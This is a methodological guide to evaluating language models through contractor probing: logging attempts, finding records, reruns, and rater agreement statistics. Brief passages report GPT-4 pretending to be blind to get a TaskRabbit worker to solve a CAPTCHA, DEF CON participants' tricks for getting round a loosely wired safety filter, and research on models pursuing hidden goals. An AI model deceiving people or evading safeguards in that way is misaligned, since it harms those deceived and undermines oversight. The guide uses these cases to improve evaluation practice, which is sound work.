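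The advertisement contains no results, but Barnes later described how well some of ARC's judgements had held up. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, she said that her team had tested GPT-4 before its release and forecast how quickly the public would get it to do things the team had thought it could not do. The public found fewer of these than the team expected. She had seen large gains in capability, but they came from OpenAI's continued training and not from a single prompting trick. This is modest support for careful claims about what a model cannot do, since it is one team's recollection about one model.

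Barnes also said that evaluators lacked good evidence of upper limits on what models can do. She would find it more reassuring if a model couldn't learn a skill the task clearly requires, such as recognising when to abandon a plan, even after fine-tuning on examples of it. But she found that models usually learned to do about as well as people when given a reasonably large set of examples. A contractor who only has a chat window can't fine-tune the model, so anyone in that position who reports that a model can't do something should state that they tested it only with prompts.

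### What METR and AISI recommend

METR's guidelines of March 2024 focus on how to handle failures. METR calls a failure spurious, such as a refusal, a software fault or describing a task without doing it, if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and a simple fix would work on almost any task. It calls a failure real if there is no obvious fix, as when a model struggles to use information from earlier in a conversation. Trade-offs fall between the two, because a fix for one task could cause problems on another. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could produce mistakes on other tasks.

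Evaluators work through the main causes of failure on a set of practice tasks and then run the test tasks. They fix any spurious failures on the test tasks but leave real ones, having already tried to remove such failures on the practice tasks. The wider protocol in METR (2024) also sets a token budget and a number of runs for each test task.

Contractors can do much of this sorting. METR says that an attentive person who can follow complex instructions should be able to detect and correct spurious failures of behaviour without knowing the subject, and that these failures should repeat the same mistake in the same direction. The seating tips at level 1 fit this description, since anyone can see that they aren't a plan, and clarifying the request removed them. METR calls its categories reasoned guesses, which it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

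One of METR's rules lets evaluators either repair a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success straight away. This rule is unsuitable for most contractors. Counting the run as a success is defensible when the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous capability, but a developer deciding whether to promise a feature to customers faces the opposite risk, of promising something the model can't do. Contractors should therefore fix the problem, rerun the task and keep both results.

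The UK institute pays more attention to experimental design. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, AISI asks researchers to set a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, run a pilot, and report failed techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI's techniques include splitting up tasks, providing tools and choosing the best of several answers, as in the levels above. It also uses methods that a contractor could hardly run by hand, such as having several copies of a model criticise one another.

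AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. But it also says that current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. A guide writer therefore has to test a prompt that worked on last year's model before including it in this year's guide.

AISI belongs to NAAIMES, whose guidance of July 2026 refers readers to the AISI protocol for detail. NAAIMES adds a rule that contractors can easily follow, which is to record each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the result. It also asks evaluators to record which provider runs the model, because the same model's capabilities can differ between providers. NAAIMES wrote its guidance for software-graded tests, so its advice on records and separate test items applies better to contractors than its advice on scoring.

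METR has the clearest rule for when to stop. Evaluators must declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, though they don't have to rule out that one strategy in a hundred would do it. A contractor can sign a similar statement, such as "I completed all seven levels as written and know of no simple change that I haven't tried or reported". If the contractor does know of one, the coordinator can write the next card about it.

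### Prompting advice for reasoning models

"Think step by step" is the piece of older advice most likely to have stopped helping. The phrase asks a model to write out its working before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought. Reasoning models are trained to do this, so the request adds little. Official guidance has shifted accordingly. In 2024 METR listed the ability to do chain-of-thought reasoning among the minimum features that evaluators should provide. In 2025 AISI still included it among the prompt techniques to exhaust. In 2026 NAAIMES gave advice on the reasoning setting, saying that raising it generally improves performance, at greater cost and by an amount that depends on the subject.

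The phrase may still help a particular model, for instance one with its reasoning switched off. The guide writer can check by running the practice cards with and without it. If there's no clear gain, the guide should leave the phrase out, because every extra instruction is one more thing that contractors may word differently.

Worked examples are probably less important now too, since current chat models can usually follow a description. They still help when a format is hard to describe. Level 3 therefore comes after the clarified request and isn't part of it.

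Another piece of old advice is to set the temperature to zero to get the same answer every time. NAAIMES warns that answers can vary even then, for example because of how the provider groups requests, so contractors still need to try each prompt more than once.

Short limits on how long a model may work are now a more serious problem. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the token budget for models with tools from one million to ten million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for its successor.

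More computing time doesn't help with every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Longer thinking should therefore help more with a seating plan, where the model can check each table against the rules, than with a letter of condolence, where it has nothing definite to check against.

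Contractors rarely see token budgets, but they can see the reasoning setting and notice when an answer breaks off. If the success rate is still rising at the highest setting they have, they should report the result as a lower bound and ask the coordinator for a larger token budget before anyone concludes that the model can't do the task.

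## Recording attempts and findings

A result such as "16 of 20 seating plans succeeded" is useful only if someone else can look up which model made the plans, with what settings, and what went wrong in the other four attempts. Contractors keep this information in an attempt log, which has one line for each attempt, and in finding records, which are completed forms that link a claim about the model to the transcript, settings and attempts behind it. A contractor who makes 110 attempts might fill in only two or three finding records.

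Evaluators often leave this information out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 50,461 reported benchmark results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one field needed for minimal reproducibility. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers supplied practically none.

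No published standard quite fits conversational probing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers tests that run without a person in the conversation. NAAIMES (2026) excludes the interpretation of results. Forms for reporting flaws in AI systems are closer, because a person fills them in after using the system. But they describe a problem, and a capability record also has to show how often the model succeeded.

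### The form

| Field | What to enter | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and access | Exact version, and the app, website or API used | One name can cover several versions and products. |
| Date and time | Start of each session | The model may change during the project. |
| Guide and card | Version of the guide, and the card's number and text | A reworded card is a different test. |
| System prompt | Full text, or "hidden" | It may forbid or assist the task. |
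| Settings | Temperature, reasoning setting, length limit | A success may depend on them. |
| Tools | Each tool that was on, and any memory of earlier chats | The claim covers the model with those tools. |
| Elicitation level | 1 to 7, with any departure from the script | It shows how much help the model had. |
| Transcript | Every message, complete | Others can check the verdict. |
| Attempts and successes | Both totals, with refusals and cut-off answers listed separately | A success means little without the total. |
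| Verdict | The result under the written criterion | It keeps the result apart from the contractor's impression. |
| Reason | The message or line that decided it | A second reader can find the evidence. |
| Confidence | High, medium or low, for the verdict and for any explanation | A contractor can be sure of a failure and unsure of its cause. |
| Surprises | Anything the other fields don't cover | It may suggest the next charter. |

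The first row needs the most detail. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 flaw-reporting forms and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need the model, version, access channel and location to fix a problem, but most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. "Claude", for instance, could mean any of several versions, with or without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product.

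The same row should also name the provider running the model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format for evaluation results and used it to compare published results with new runs of the same tests. On one reasoning test, the published answers of a small model, Pythia-6.9B, were empty and scored zero. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the settings treated as the signal to stop, so the software discarded everything after it. In the new runs, on different software, the model gave answers and got some right. Contractors should therefore give blank replies a separate code and report them, because the fault may lie outside the model.

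Batzner and colleagues also show why the card's number isn't enough. For another test, the old and new runs had the same 1,000 item numbers, but the text under every number was different, because a data-handling program had reordered the items before the test drew its sample. Anyone matching the results by number would have compared answers to different questions.

Contractors can't record components that are hidden from them. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes an exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in which 495 people submitted 200 reports on a language model called OLMo. While reading the reports, the organisers discovered that they had connected its safety filter more loosely than intended. When the filter caught a harmful request, it passed the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which didn't guarantee a refusal. Participants had no way of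 knowing that the filter worked this way. The coordinator should ask the developer for the full configuration and store it with the records, even if contractors never see it.

A form this long will annoy people who have to fill it in twenty times a day. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared had 7 to 53 fields. Reporters wanted short forms, while the people receiving the reports wanted detail. The form that Longpre and colleagues designed requires six fields, offers up to 30, and shows only the questions that apply to the case. They have not yet measured whether this improves reporting. A probing project can save contractors more work if the coordinator fills in the first six rows once per session and software saves the transcript.

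Every field also needs an "unknown" option, which security researchers wanted when they tried an early version of the FLARE-AI form. Otherwise, a blank under "Tools" could mean that no tools were on, that the contractor couldn't tell, or that they forgot to look.

### What happened and what it might mean

Suppose a contractor tells the meal planner in message 1 that her daughter is allergic to peanuts. In message 9 she asks for grams instead of ounces, and the revised plan in message 10 includes noodles with 60 g of peanut butter. She asks whether the plan suits everyone, and the planner replies that it does. In message 13 she asks for a list of all dietary restrictions mentioned so far. The planner lists the peanut allergy and replaces the noodles.

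A poor entry for this transcript might read:

> The planner forgot the allergy when I switched to metric. Then it lied about it, and only owned up when I pressed it.

A good entry would be:

> I stated the allergy in message 1 and asked for grams in message 9. The planner included peanut butter in message 10 and wrote in message 12 that the plan suited everyone. When I asked for all restrictions, it listed the allergy and replaced the dish (message 14). I have high confidence that message 10 makes this a failure. The change of units may have contributed, but my confidence in that explanation is low because I haven't tried the same conversation without it.

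The poor entry makes three claims that the transcript doesn't support. "Forgot" fits badly with message 14, where the planner names an allergy that nobody had mentioned since message 1. "When I switched to metric" implies a cause, but the planner might have slipped at the tenth message anyway. "Lied" goes furthest beyond the evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that deceiving someone requires having an accurate picture of the facts while giving false information, but a planner that never checked the recipes could also have answered yes.

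Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticised research on whether models secretly pursue goals of their own. One study of models playing chess defined "hacks" to include unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such a move might simply be bad. If a form contains only the word "hack", nobody can tell the two cases apart without going back to the games.

Contractors often ask a model why it made a mistake. If the planner replies "I overlooked the allergy", that reply belongs under "Observed", as something the planner wrote. It is weak evidence about what caused the mistake. Any reasoning the model displays before its answer is also weak evidence, because it may reflect only part of the process that produced the answer.

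### Counting every attempt

Suppose a contractor sends the developer three transcripts in which a model solves a hard puzzle. The table shows how the meaning of these transcripts depends on the total number of attempts. The last column is for a model that can't really solve the puzzle and gets the answer by luck in 1% of attempts.

| Attempts behind the three successes | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate | Chance of three or more successes by luck |
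|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% | 1 in 8,800 |
| 30 | 10% | 2% to 27% | 1 in 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% | 58% |

Three successes in three attempts are strong evidence that the model can solve the puzzle, though its success rate could still be as low as 29%. Three successes in 300 attempts are the number expected from luck alone. The transcripts of the successes could be identical in both cases, so the developer can't tell which case it is unless the contractor logged the 297 failures.

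Software should do the logging where possible. At DEF CON, the system stored every prompt and output, so participants couldn't mislead the organisers by submitting only the failures. McGregor and colleagues still found reports whose arguments didn't match the stored data. If contractors keep the log by hand, the coordinator can compare the number of lines with the number of conversations in the account's history. Abandoned conversations, refusals and timeouts need a line too, or contractors may drop an attempt that is going badly and call it a false start.

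### How striking cases distort a summary

A summary that draws only on memorable cases can mislead even if contractors log everything. Suppose twenty contractors each test a meal planner on twenty meals and send in their worst failure. If the planner fails 10% of the time, about 88% of the contractors will have a failure to send. If it fails 40% of the time, practically all of them will. The developer would receive 17 or 18 transcripts in the first case and 20 in the second, although the failure rate is four times as high in the second.

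Summerfield and colleagues compare this with research in the 1960s and 1970s on teaching sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and the story became famous. But researchers hadn't worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting many of Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs that repeatedly begged for an orange.

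People also drop details when they retell striking cases. In a well-known test, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to get a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. According to Summerfield and colleagues, people who cite the story often leave out that the researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. A field in the record for help given to the model would have let anyone repeating the story look this up.

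They recommend that every example come with a note of how often the behaviour occurs and in what circumstances. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for a sample question and answer, representative statistics, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. For the planner, a summary might read: "The planner failed in 6 of 60 conversations, and five of those failures came after a change of guests. Transcript 31 is typical, and transcript 44 is the most serious." Choosing the typical case at random from the failures prevents the writer's preferences from affecting the choice.

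A single striking failure is still worth recording as a lead. The DEF CON organisers at first rejected single prompts that produced a bad answer, since one failure doesn't show a systematic flaw. They then offered $50 for interesting single cases and $500 for systematic ones. They received many tricks for getting around the safety filter, and by the end of the first day they had stopped paying $50 for those. But one participant who started with single cases went on to win several $500 awards. A probing form can include a box marked "lead, not yet repeated" to keep such cases out of the totals until somebody has tested them.

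### Notes, categories, or both

Reporting formats in past red-teaming exercises ranged from free text to mandatory templates, according to Feffer and colleagues. Free text lets contractors report things the guide writer didn't anticipate, but makes it hard to count how many of them saw a given problem. If 12 of 40 contractors mention a problem with metric units, the other 28 may not have seen it, or may have seen it and written about something else. McGregor and colleagues gave participants only a free-text box for judging individual outputs. They concluded that letting people label each output would have been the most powerful single improvement to their tools.

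Fixed categories are easy to count, but the choices can shape the answers, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment. A mix of fixed categories and free text works best for most projects. The contractor picks an outcome, then picks one of perhaps six descriptions of what went wrong, including "other" and "can't tell", and adds a sentence of explanation in their own words. The descriptions should be of visible events, such as "included a forbidden ingredient", and causes should go in the explanation.

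Similar notes will eventually accumulate in the "other" box. If the coordinator adds the category "wrong unit conversion" after 120 records, and contractors use it in 9 of the next 60, the rate for those 60 records is 15%. Dividing by all 180 records would give 5%, but that treats the first 120 as free of such errors when nobody was looking for them.

Batzner and colleagues deal with a similar problem by giving their format version numbers. New versions add fields, and old records stay valid under the version in which they were written. A probing project can do the same:

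- Never change the meaning of an existing category or reuse its code.
- If the new category splits an old one, keep the old one as a heading. "Included a forbidden ingredient" can divide into "named openly" and "hidden in a sauce", and the totals for the heading remain comparable.
- Mark earlier records "not assessed" for the new category. A blank might pass for a no.
- Reread the earlier transcripts if the developer needs one rate for the whole project. Add the new label in a separate column, with the date and the reader's name.

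Rereading only the earlier "other" records could miss unit errors that contractors filed under "wrong quantity". Rereading all 120 transcripts takes four hours at two minutes each. If that is too long, a random sample of 40 gives a rough estimate of the unit error rate.

### Repeating a finding

Before a finding goes into a report, a second person should try to reproduce it under a fixed rule:

Someone who has not seen the verdict sends the saved messages unchanged, each time in a new conversation, with the same model, settings and tools. They do this ten times for a claim about a success rate and thirty times for a single striking event. They log and judge every answer. The original attempt does not count towards the new total.

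Contractors estimate a failure's rate from reruns alone, leaving out the original result because they picked it for being unusual. If the failure recurs in two of thirty reruns, the estimated rate is 2 in 30.

One rerun would tell the developer very little. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, two attempts at the same card have the same outcome with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Two independent runs with success rate p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At a success rate of 80%, they agree 68% of the time, so a single rerun contradicts the original about one time in three even if nothing has changed. Batzner and colleagues use this formula to explain the results of a factual knowledge test run at a temperature of 1. The old and new scores matched in only 92% to 93% of cases, which they consider consistent with random sampling.

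Even with ten reruns, results can differ considerably by chance. Suppose the first contractor had eight successes in ten and the second has four. Two sets of ten with the same underlying rate would differ by that much, in either direction, about 17% of the time. If the second set had only two successes, the figure would fall to about 2%, and the coordinator should look for a difference in the model, the settings or the judging. If a striking event doesn't recur in thirty reruns, its true rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the 3/*n* approximation, so the report should use "did not recur in 30 attempts" rather than "false alarm".

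Long conversations are harder to repeat because the model's replies will differ. In a rerun of the peanut case, the plan may contain no peanuts when the second person asks whether it suits everyone. Sending all the saved messages from the start measures how often the failure arises in the whole conversation. With API access, the second person can instead load the saved conversation up to message 9 and have the planner write only message 10 afresh, which measures how often the failure occurs at that point, after that particular history. The two rates need separate records.

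A rerun may also fail because the developer has changed the model, its system prompt or a filter without telling anyone. Some developers put a date in the model's name, as in "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which helps testers tell versions apart, but a name such as "gemini-2.5-pro" has none. Even a dated name doesn't guarantee that the system prompt or the host's software has stayed the same.

A coordinator can watch for such changes with a few reserved cards. Sending five cards ten times each at the start of the project, and again every week, gives 50 attempts per round to compare. The best cards are ones the model gets right about half the time, since its score can then move either way. A change from 25 successes to 35 is about the smallest that would stand out from chance. If the score jumps and the older version is still available, running both versions on the same cards on the same day shows whether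 the new version caused the change.

If the model has changed, the original finding may still be true of the version the first contractor tested. Batzner and colleagues never edit an accepted record. To correct one, they add a new record that replaces it and link the two. If a record was wrong from the start, they mark it as retracted and give the reason. A probing project that does the same can still tell a developer what the planner did in March, even after a rerun in June gives a different result.

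## Measuring reliability and revising the guide

When a second contractor gets a different result, the model may have answered differently, the contractor may have asked differently, or someone may have judged a similar answer differently. A coordinator can find out which by repeating one part of the work and keeping the rest the same.

| Question | What to repeat | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
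| Do raters agree on one transcript? | A second person judges the saved conversation. | The conversation and the success criterion |
| Do contractors reach the same verdict about one model? | A second contractor holds new conversations and judges them. | The model, guide and settings |
| Does the verdict hold on another day? | The same contractor repeats the session two weeks later. | The contractor, guide and model version |

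The transcripts are the best place to start, because totals don't show why two contractors disagree. If each contractor judged their own conversations, the disagreement could come from how they asked or how they judged.

A change in results between two days can also come from the contractor. After two weeks, someone may have become stricter, or so used to a model that they no longer notice some of its mistakes. To check for this, the coordinator can mix ten old transcripts into the new batch without marking them. If the contractor now fails answers that they passed before, their judgement has changed, whether or not the model has too.

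### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 attempts, marking each one yes for a success or no for a failure. The table shows possible results when successes are common and when they are rare.

| | Common successes | Rare successes |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 50 | 2 |
| Both answer no | 30 | 88 |
| Only the first rater answers yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second rater answers yes | 10 | 5 |
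| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Raw agreement is higher when successes are rare, but most of it would occur even if the raters weren't reading the transcripts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that would result if each rater gave the same number of yes verdicts but assigned them at random:

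κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

When successes are common, each rater answers yes 60 times. Two random verdicts would both be yes with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both be no with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so chance gives 52% agreement. The raters agree 80% of the time, which is 28 of the 48 points available above chance, so kappa is 28/48, or 0.58. When successes are rare, each rater answers yes only 7 times, chance gives 87% agreement, and the raters gain just 3 of the remaining 13 points. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

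The low kappa reflects a real problem. Of the 100 attempts, at least one rater judged 12 successful, but both agreed on only 2 of those. If the developer wants to know whether the model can ever do the task, the answer depends on those 12 attempts. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes the same effect in verdicts by language models, where raw agreement can be high while kappa is near zero if most verdicts are failures.

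Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two models under attack. One of the researchers labelled every answer by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. All eight evaluators agreed on 89% of the answers, but 39 of the 48 successes were among the other 11%. One evaluator matched the human label 92% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.21, because it missed 35 of the successes and counted 45 other answers as successes. Two evaluators ranked the models in opposite orders, although the human labels showed little difference between the models.

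These evaluators were programs judging harm, so the figures don't predict how well contractors would judge a capability. But rare successes cause the same difficulty for any rater. A second person should read every claimed success and a random sample of the claimed failures. If the first rater reports 93 failures and the second finds 2 successes in a random sample of 30 of them, the first has probably missed about 6, though the sample is so small that the true number could be much higher or lower.

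Kappa falls as successes become rarer, even if the raters are equally careful. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of successes and 95% of failures correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on about 90% of records however common successes are, but their kappa is 0.81 if half the attempts succeed and 0.40 if 4% do. A lower kappa on a harder task therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the raters have become worse. Reporting the four counts along with kappa lets readers see whether rare successes could explain a low value.

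Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of raters, allows for records that some of them skipped, and can treat near misses on a scale as smaller disagreements. Its formula is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same record, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between verdicts paired at random from the whole set. For the two outcomes in the table, alpha is 0.59 and 0.24, almost the same as kappa.

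The two measures can differ more on a scale. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of answers on five levels. For GPT-4o's answers, they chose the same level 79% of the time, but alpha was 0.94 because most disagreements were small. The high alpha is reassuring if the developer will use average ratings, but less so if "moderately harmful" counts as a failure and "mildly harmful" doesn't, since a difference of one level can then change the result. The choice of pass mark also affects the success rate. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more on one five-point scale as successes, the attack success rate was 4.6%, but it fell to 1.3% when they counted only the top score.

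By a common convention, an alpha of 0.80 is good and anything below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. These thresholds don't vary with the task. An alpha of 0.70 would be very good for judging whether a reply is tactful, but if two people counting the words in a line reach only 0.70, one of them is making a lot of mistakes.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Kappa and alpha measure only how far raters agree. Raters can agree closely because they all apply the same mistaken rule, lack the same knowledge or trust the same fluent style. For example, two raters who don't know that satay contains peanuts will agree that the planner's dinner is safe.

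In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other did so for 92%. But their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.28 and 0.34. The more consistent model was also the more generous, scoring answers an average of 23 points higher than the people did. Larger models may well be better judges, but having the same rater score the answers again couldn't reveal this kind of error in a model of any size.

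People have similar blind spots. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. To help with these blind spots, the guide can list dishes that contain nuts for graders of the planner, and a program can count the words for the task with numbered lines.

When no list or program can determine the correct verdict, researchers can agree on verdicts for a few transcripts in advance and mix those transcripts into the contractors' work. They should include some transcripts in which the model fails fluently and some in which it succeeds clumsily. If all of these transcripts are easy to judge, contractors can score 100% on them and still make the same mistake on difficult ones.

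### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale attempt to learn about language models from crowdworkers' conversations. Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, to make an AI assistant say offensive or harmful things. The instructions suggested a few topics and asked for one topic per conversation, but deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Workers first briefly described what they planned to try. At each turn they saw two answers and chose the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a bad answer. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. Workers then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five conversations.

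The researchers assigned workers to models at random without telling them which model they had. The models came in three sizes, each with four versions: a plain model, one given examples of helpful and harmless conversations, one that showed only the least harmful of sixteen answers according to a scoring model, and one trained further on people's preferences.

Workers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of them as successful. On the scoring model's ratings, the models trained on preferences became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other versions showed no trend. Workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version, so the choice of measure affected one of the study's main findings.

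To measure agreement about success, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts. They used Fleiss's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. Among the original worker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were simply success or failure. It rose to 0.55 without the original worker, possibly because workers knew what they had been aiming for and judged the answers in that light. A contractor who has spent an hour trying to get a seating plan may similarly overrate one that leaves out a guest, so it is worth having someone else judge at least a sample.

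Some workers completed tasks quickly by reusing a template sentence that asked for an insulting term for some target, changing only the target and the first letter. Ganguli and colleagues explain that Mechanical Turk workers had an incentive to do this because they earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, regardless of effort. The researchers paid reviewers by the hour instead, following advice that task quotas add to the stress of reading harmful material.

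A capability project that pays per attempt could get forty copies of one puzzle with the names changed. If all forty fail, the developer learns almost nothing about other puzzles. The developer can easily find many such templates by sorting the opening messages alphabetically.

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some workers were much better than others at getting harmful answers. To check whether this had distorted their comparisons, the researchers fitted a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline, and the main results held.

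Because this was red-teaming with an undefined criterion, its kappas are a poor guide to how well contractors would agree when applying a written rule. The templates and uneven workloads are more relevant, since both can occur even when contractors aren't trying to make the model misbehave.

### Later evidence on raters

Later studies also found that a single person's judgement is often unreliable, although most covered qualities that are harder to define than a word count. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), 124 crowdworkers rated 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities. Differences between the conversations accounted for an estimated 12% (for humanness) to 30% (for accuracy and satisfaction) of the variation in single ratings, and the rest came from the raters and chance. When about five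 ratings were averaged, the share due to the conversations was 41% to 69%.

Ratings of many of the qualities also rose and fell together, which suggests that raters formed one overall impression and used it to answer most of the questions. Someone who enjoys a conversation with the meal planner may likewise give it a good mark for keeping track of allergies, even if they haven't checked the ingredients. A guide should ask a few questions about visible events rather than many about general quality.

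Experts don't necessarily agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from language models after a 90-minute practice session. On each of eight questions, only 9% to 30% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's ratings reflected differences between the answers. The figure was lowest for whether an answer made the model's limitations clear, where alpha was −0.20. Of the answers that one psychiatrist rated 4 out of 5 on this question, another rated 96% as 2.

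Interviews explained the gap. The stricter psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Jafari and colleagues regard this as a disagreement about values that better measurement can't resolve. Measurement probably can't settle which standard is better, but a guide could still say which one to apply, though the developer would have to defend that choice. The psychiatrists would then probably agree much more often.

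*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that experts judging supportive conversations agreed with each other more than crowdworkers did, with a median alpha of 0.55 among the experts. But even the experts' agreement depended on the question, with alphas ranging from 0.29 to 0.78.

The number of raters a project needs depends on the question they are answering. *SimBench* (2025) describes a collection called DICES, in which 173 people judged the safety of answers in 990 conversations, with about 72 ratings per question. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied how many raters such data needs for a reliable statistical test. By one measure, the best number per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items. A strict person tends to be strict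 every time, so a thousand ratings from ten people contain less information than a thousand from different people. These numbers apply to opinions about safety, while a factual check, such as whether a line has nine words, needs only two careful people and a word counter.

### Separating contractors from models

If each contractor probes a different model, nobody can tell whether a difference in the results comes from the models or the contractors. A crossed design avoids this by having every contractor probe every model. The invented results below show successes out of twenty attempts.

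| Contractor | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 18 | 11 | 7 | 12 |
| Imran | 12 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Tess | 12 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Average | 14 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

If Rosa had probed only model A and Tess only model C, A would have led by 13 successes. If they had swapped, A would have led by 5. The crossed design gives a lead of 8. Because the same three contractors contribute to each model's average, a strict contractor lowers all three averages equally.

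The coordinator can also calculate how much of the variation comes from each source. Each result is the sum of the overall average, an effect of the contractor, an effect of the model and a remainder. A standard analysis of variance gives a variance of 14.7 between models, 2.7 between contractors and 4.0 for the remainder. About 69% of the variation in a single contractor's count therefore comes from the models, which is good for one person's work.

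*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), whose title gives its conclusion, uses two coefficients that help a coordinator decide how many contractors to hire. Applied to *k* contractors probing several models, they are

relative reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ᵣ/*k*)

absolute reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + (σ²꜀ + σ²ᵣ)/*k*)

where σ²ₘ, σ²꜀ and σ²ᵣ are the variances for models, contractors and the remainder. Relative reliability matters if the developer wants to rank the models, because a contractor's general strictness doesn't affect a ranking. Absolute reliability matters if a model has to reach a fixed threshold, such as sixteen successes in twenty, since a strict contractor could then make it fail. In the example, one contractor gives a relative reliability of 0.79 and an absolute reliability of 0.69. Three contractors raise these to 0.92 and 0.87.

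The remainder mixes chance with any tendency for particular contractors to do well with particular models. Rosa's 18 with model A might be luck, or she might have found a way of asking that works well with that model. One count per contractor and model can't separate these explanations, but a second set of twenty attempts for each pairing could. Random sampling alone would produce a variance of 4 to 5 at these success rates, so the remainder of 4.0 gives no reason to think that any contractor does especially well with a particular model.

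Even the differences between contractors may be due to chance. Three people with identical habits would differ at least this much about 16% of the time, so the coordinator shouldn't yet tell Tess that she is too strict. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) addresses this by running the same calculations on synthetic data in which the measuring instrument has no effect. A coordinator can do something similar in a spreadsheet by generating random successes at the same rate for every contractor and seeing how much their results differ.

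People improve with practice, so each contractor should take the models in a different order. Rosa could start with A, Imran with B and Tess with C. Contractors also shouldn't know which model is which. The main drawback is the extra work, because three contractors and three models require nine sets of attempts instead of three. A developer who needs only a rough ranking may accept fewer attempts per set, but using only one contractor per model would remove the comparison that makes the design useful.

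### How likely everyone is to miss a capability

When contractors are looking for a new capability rather than measuring a known task, the greater danger is that none of them finds it. If each contractor independently finds a capability with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for a run of failed attempts. With *p* = 0.3, five contractors all miss it 17% of the time and ten all miss it 3% of the time. It takes nine contractors to bring the chance below 5%.

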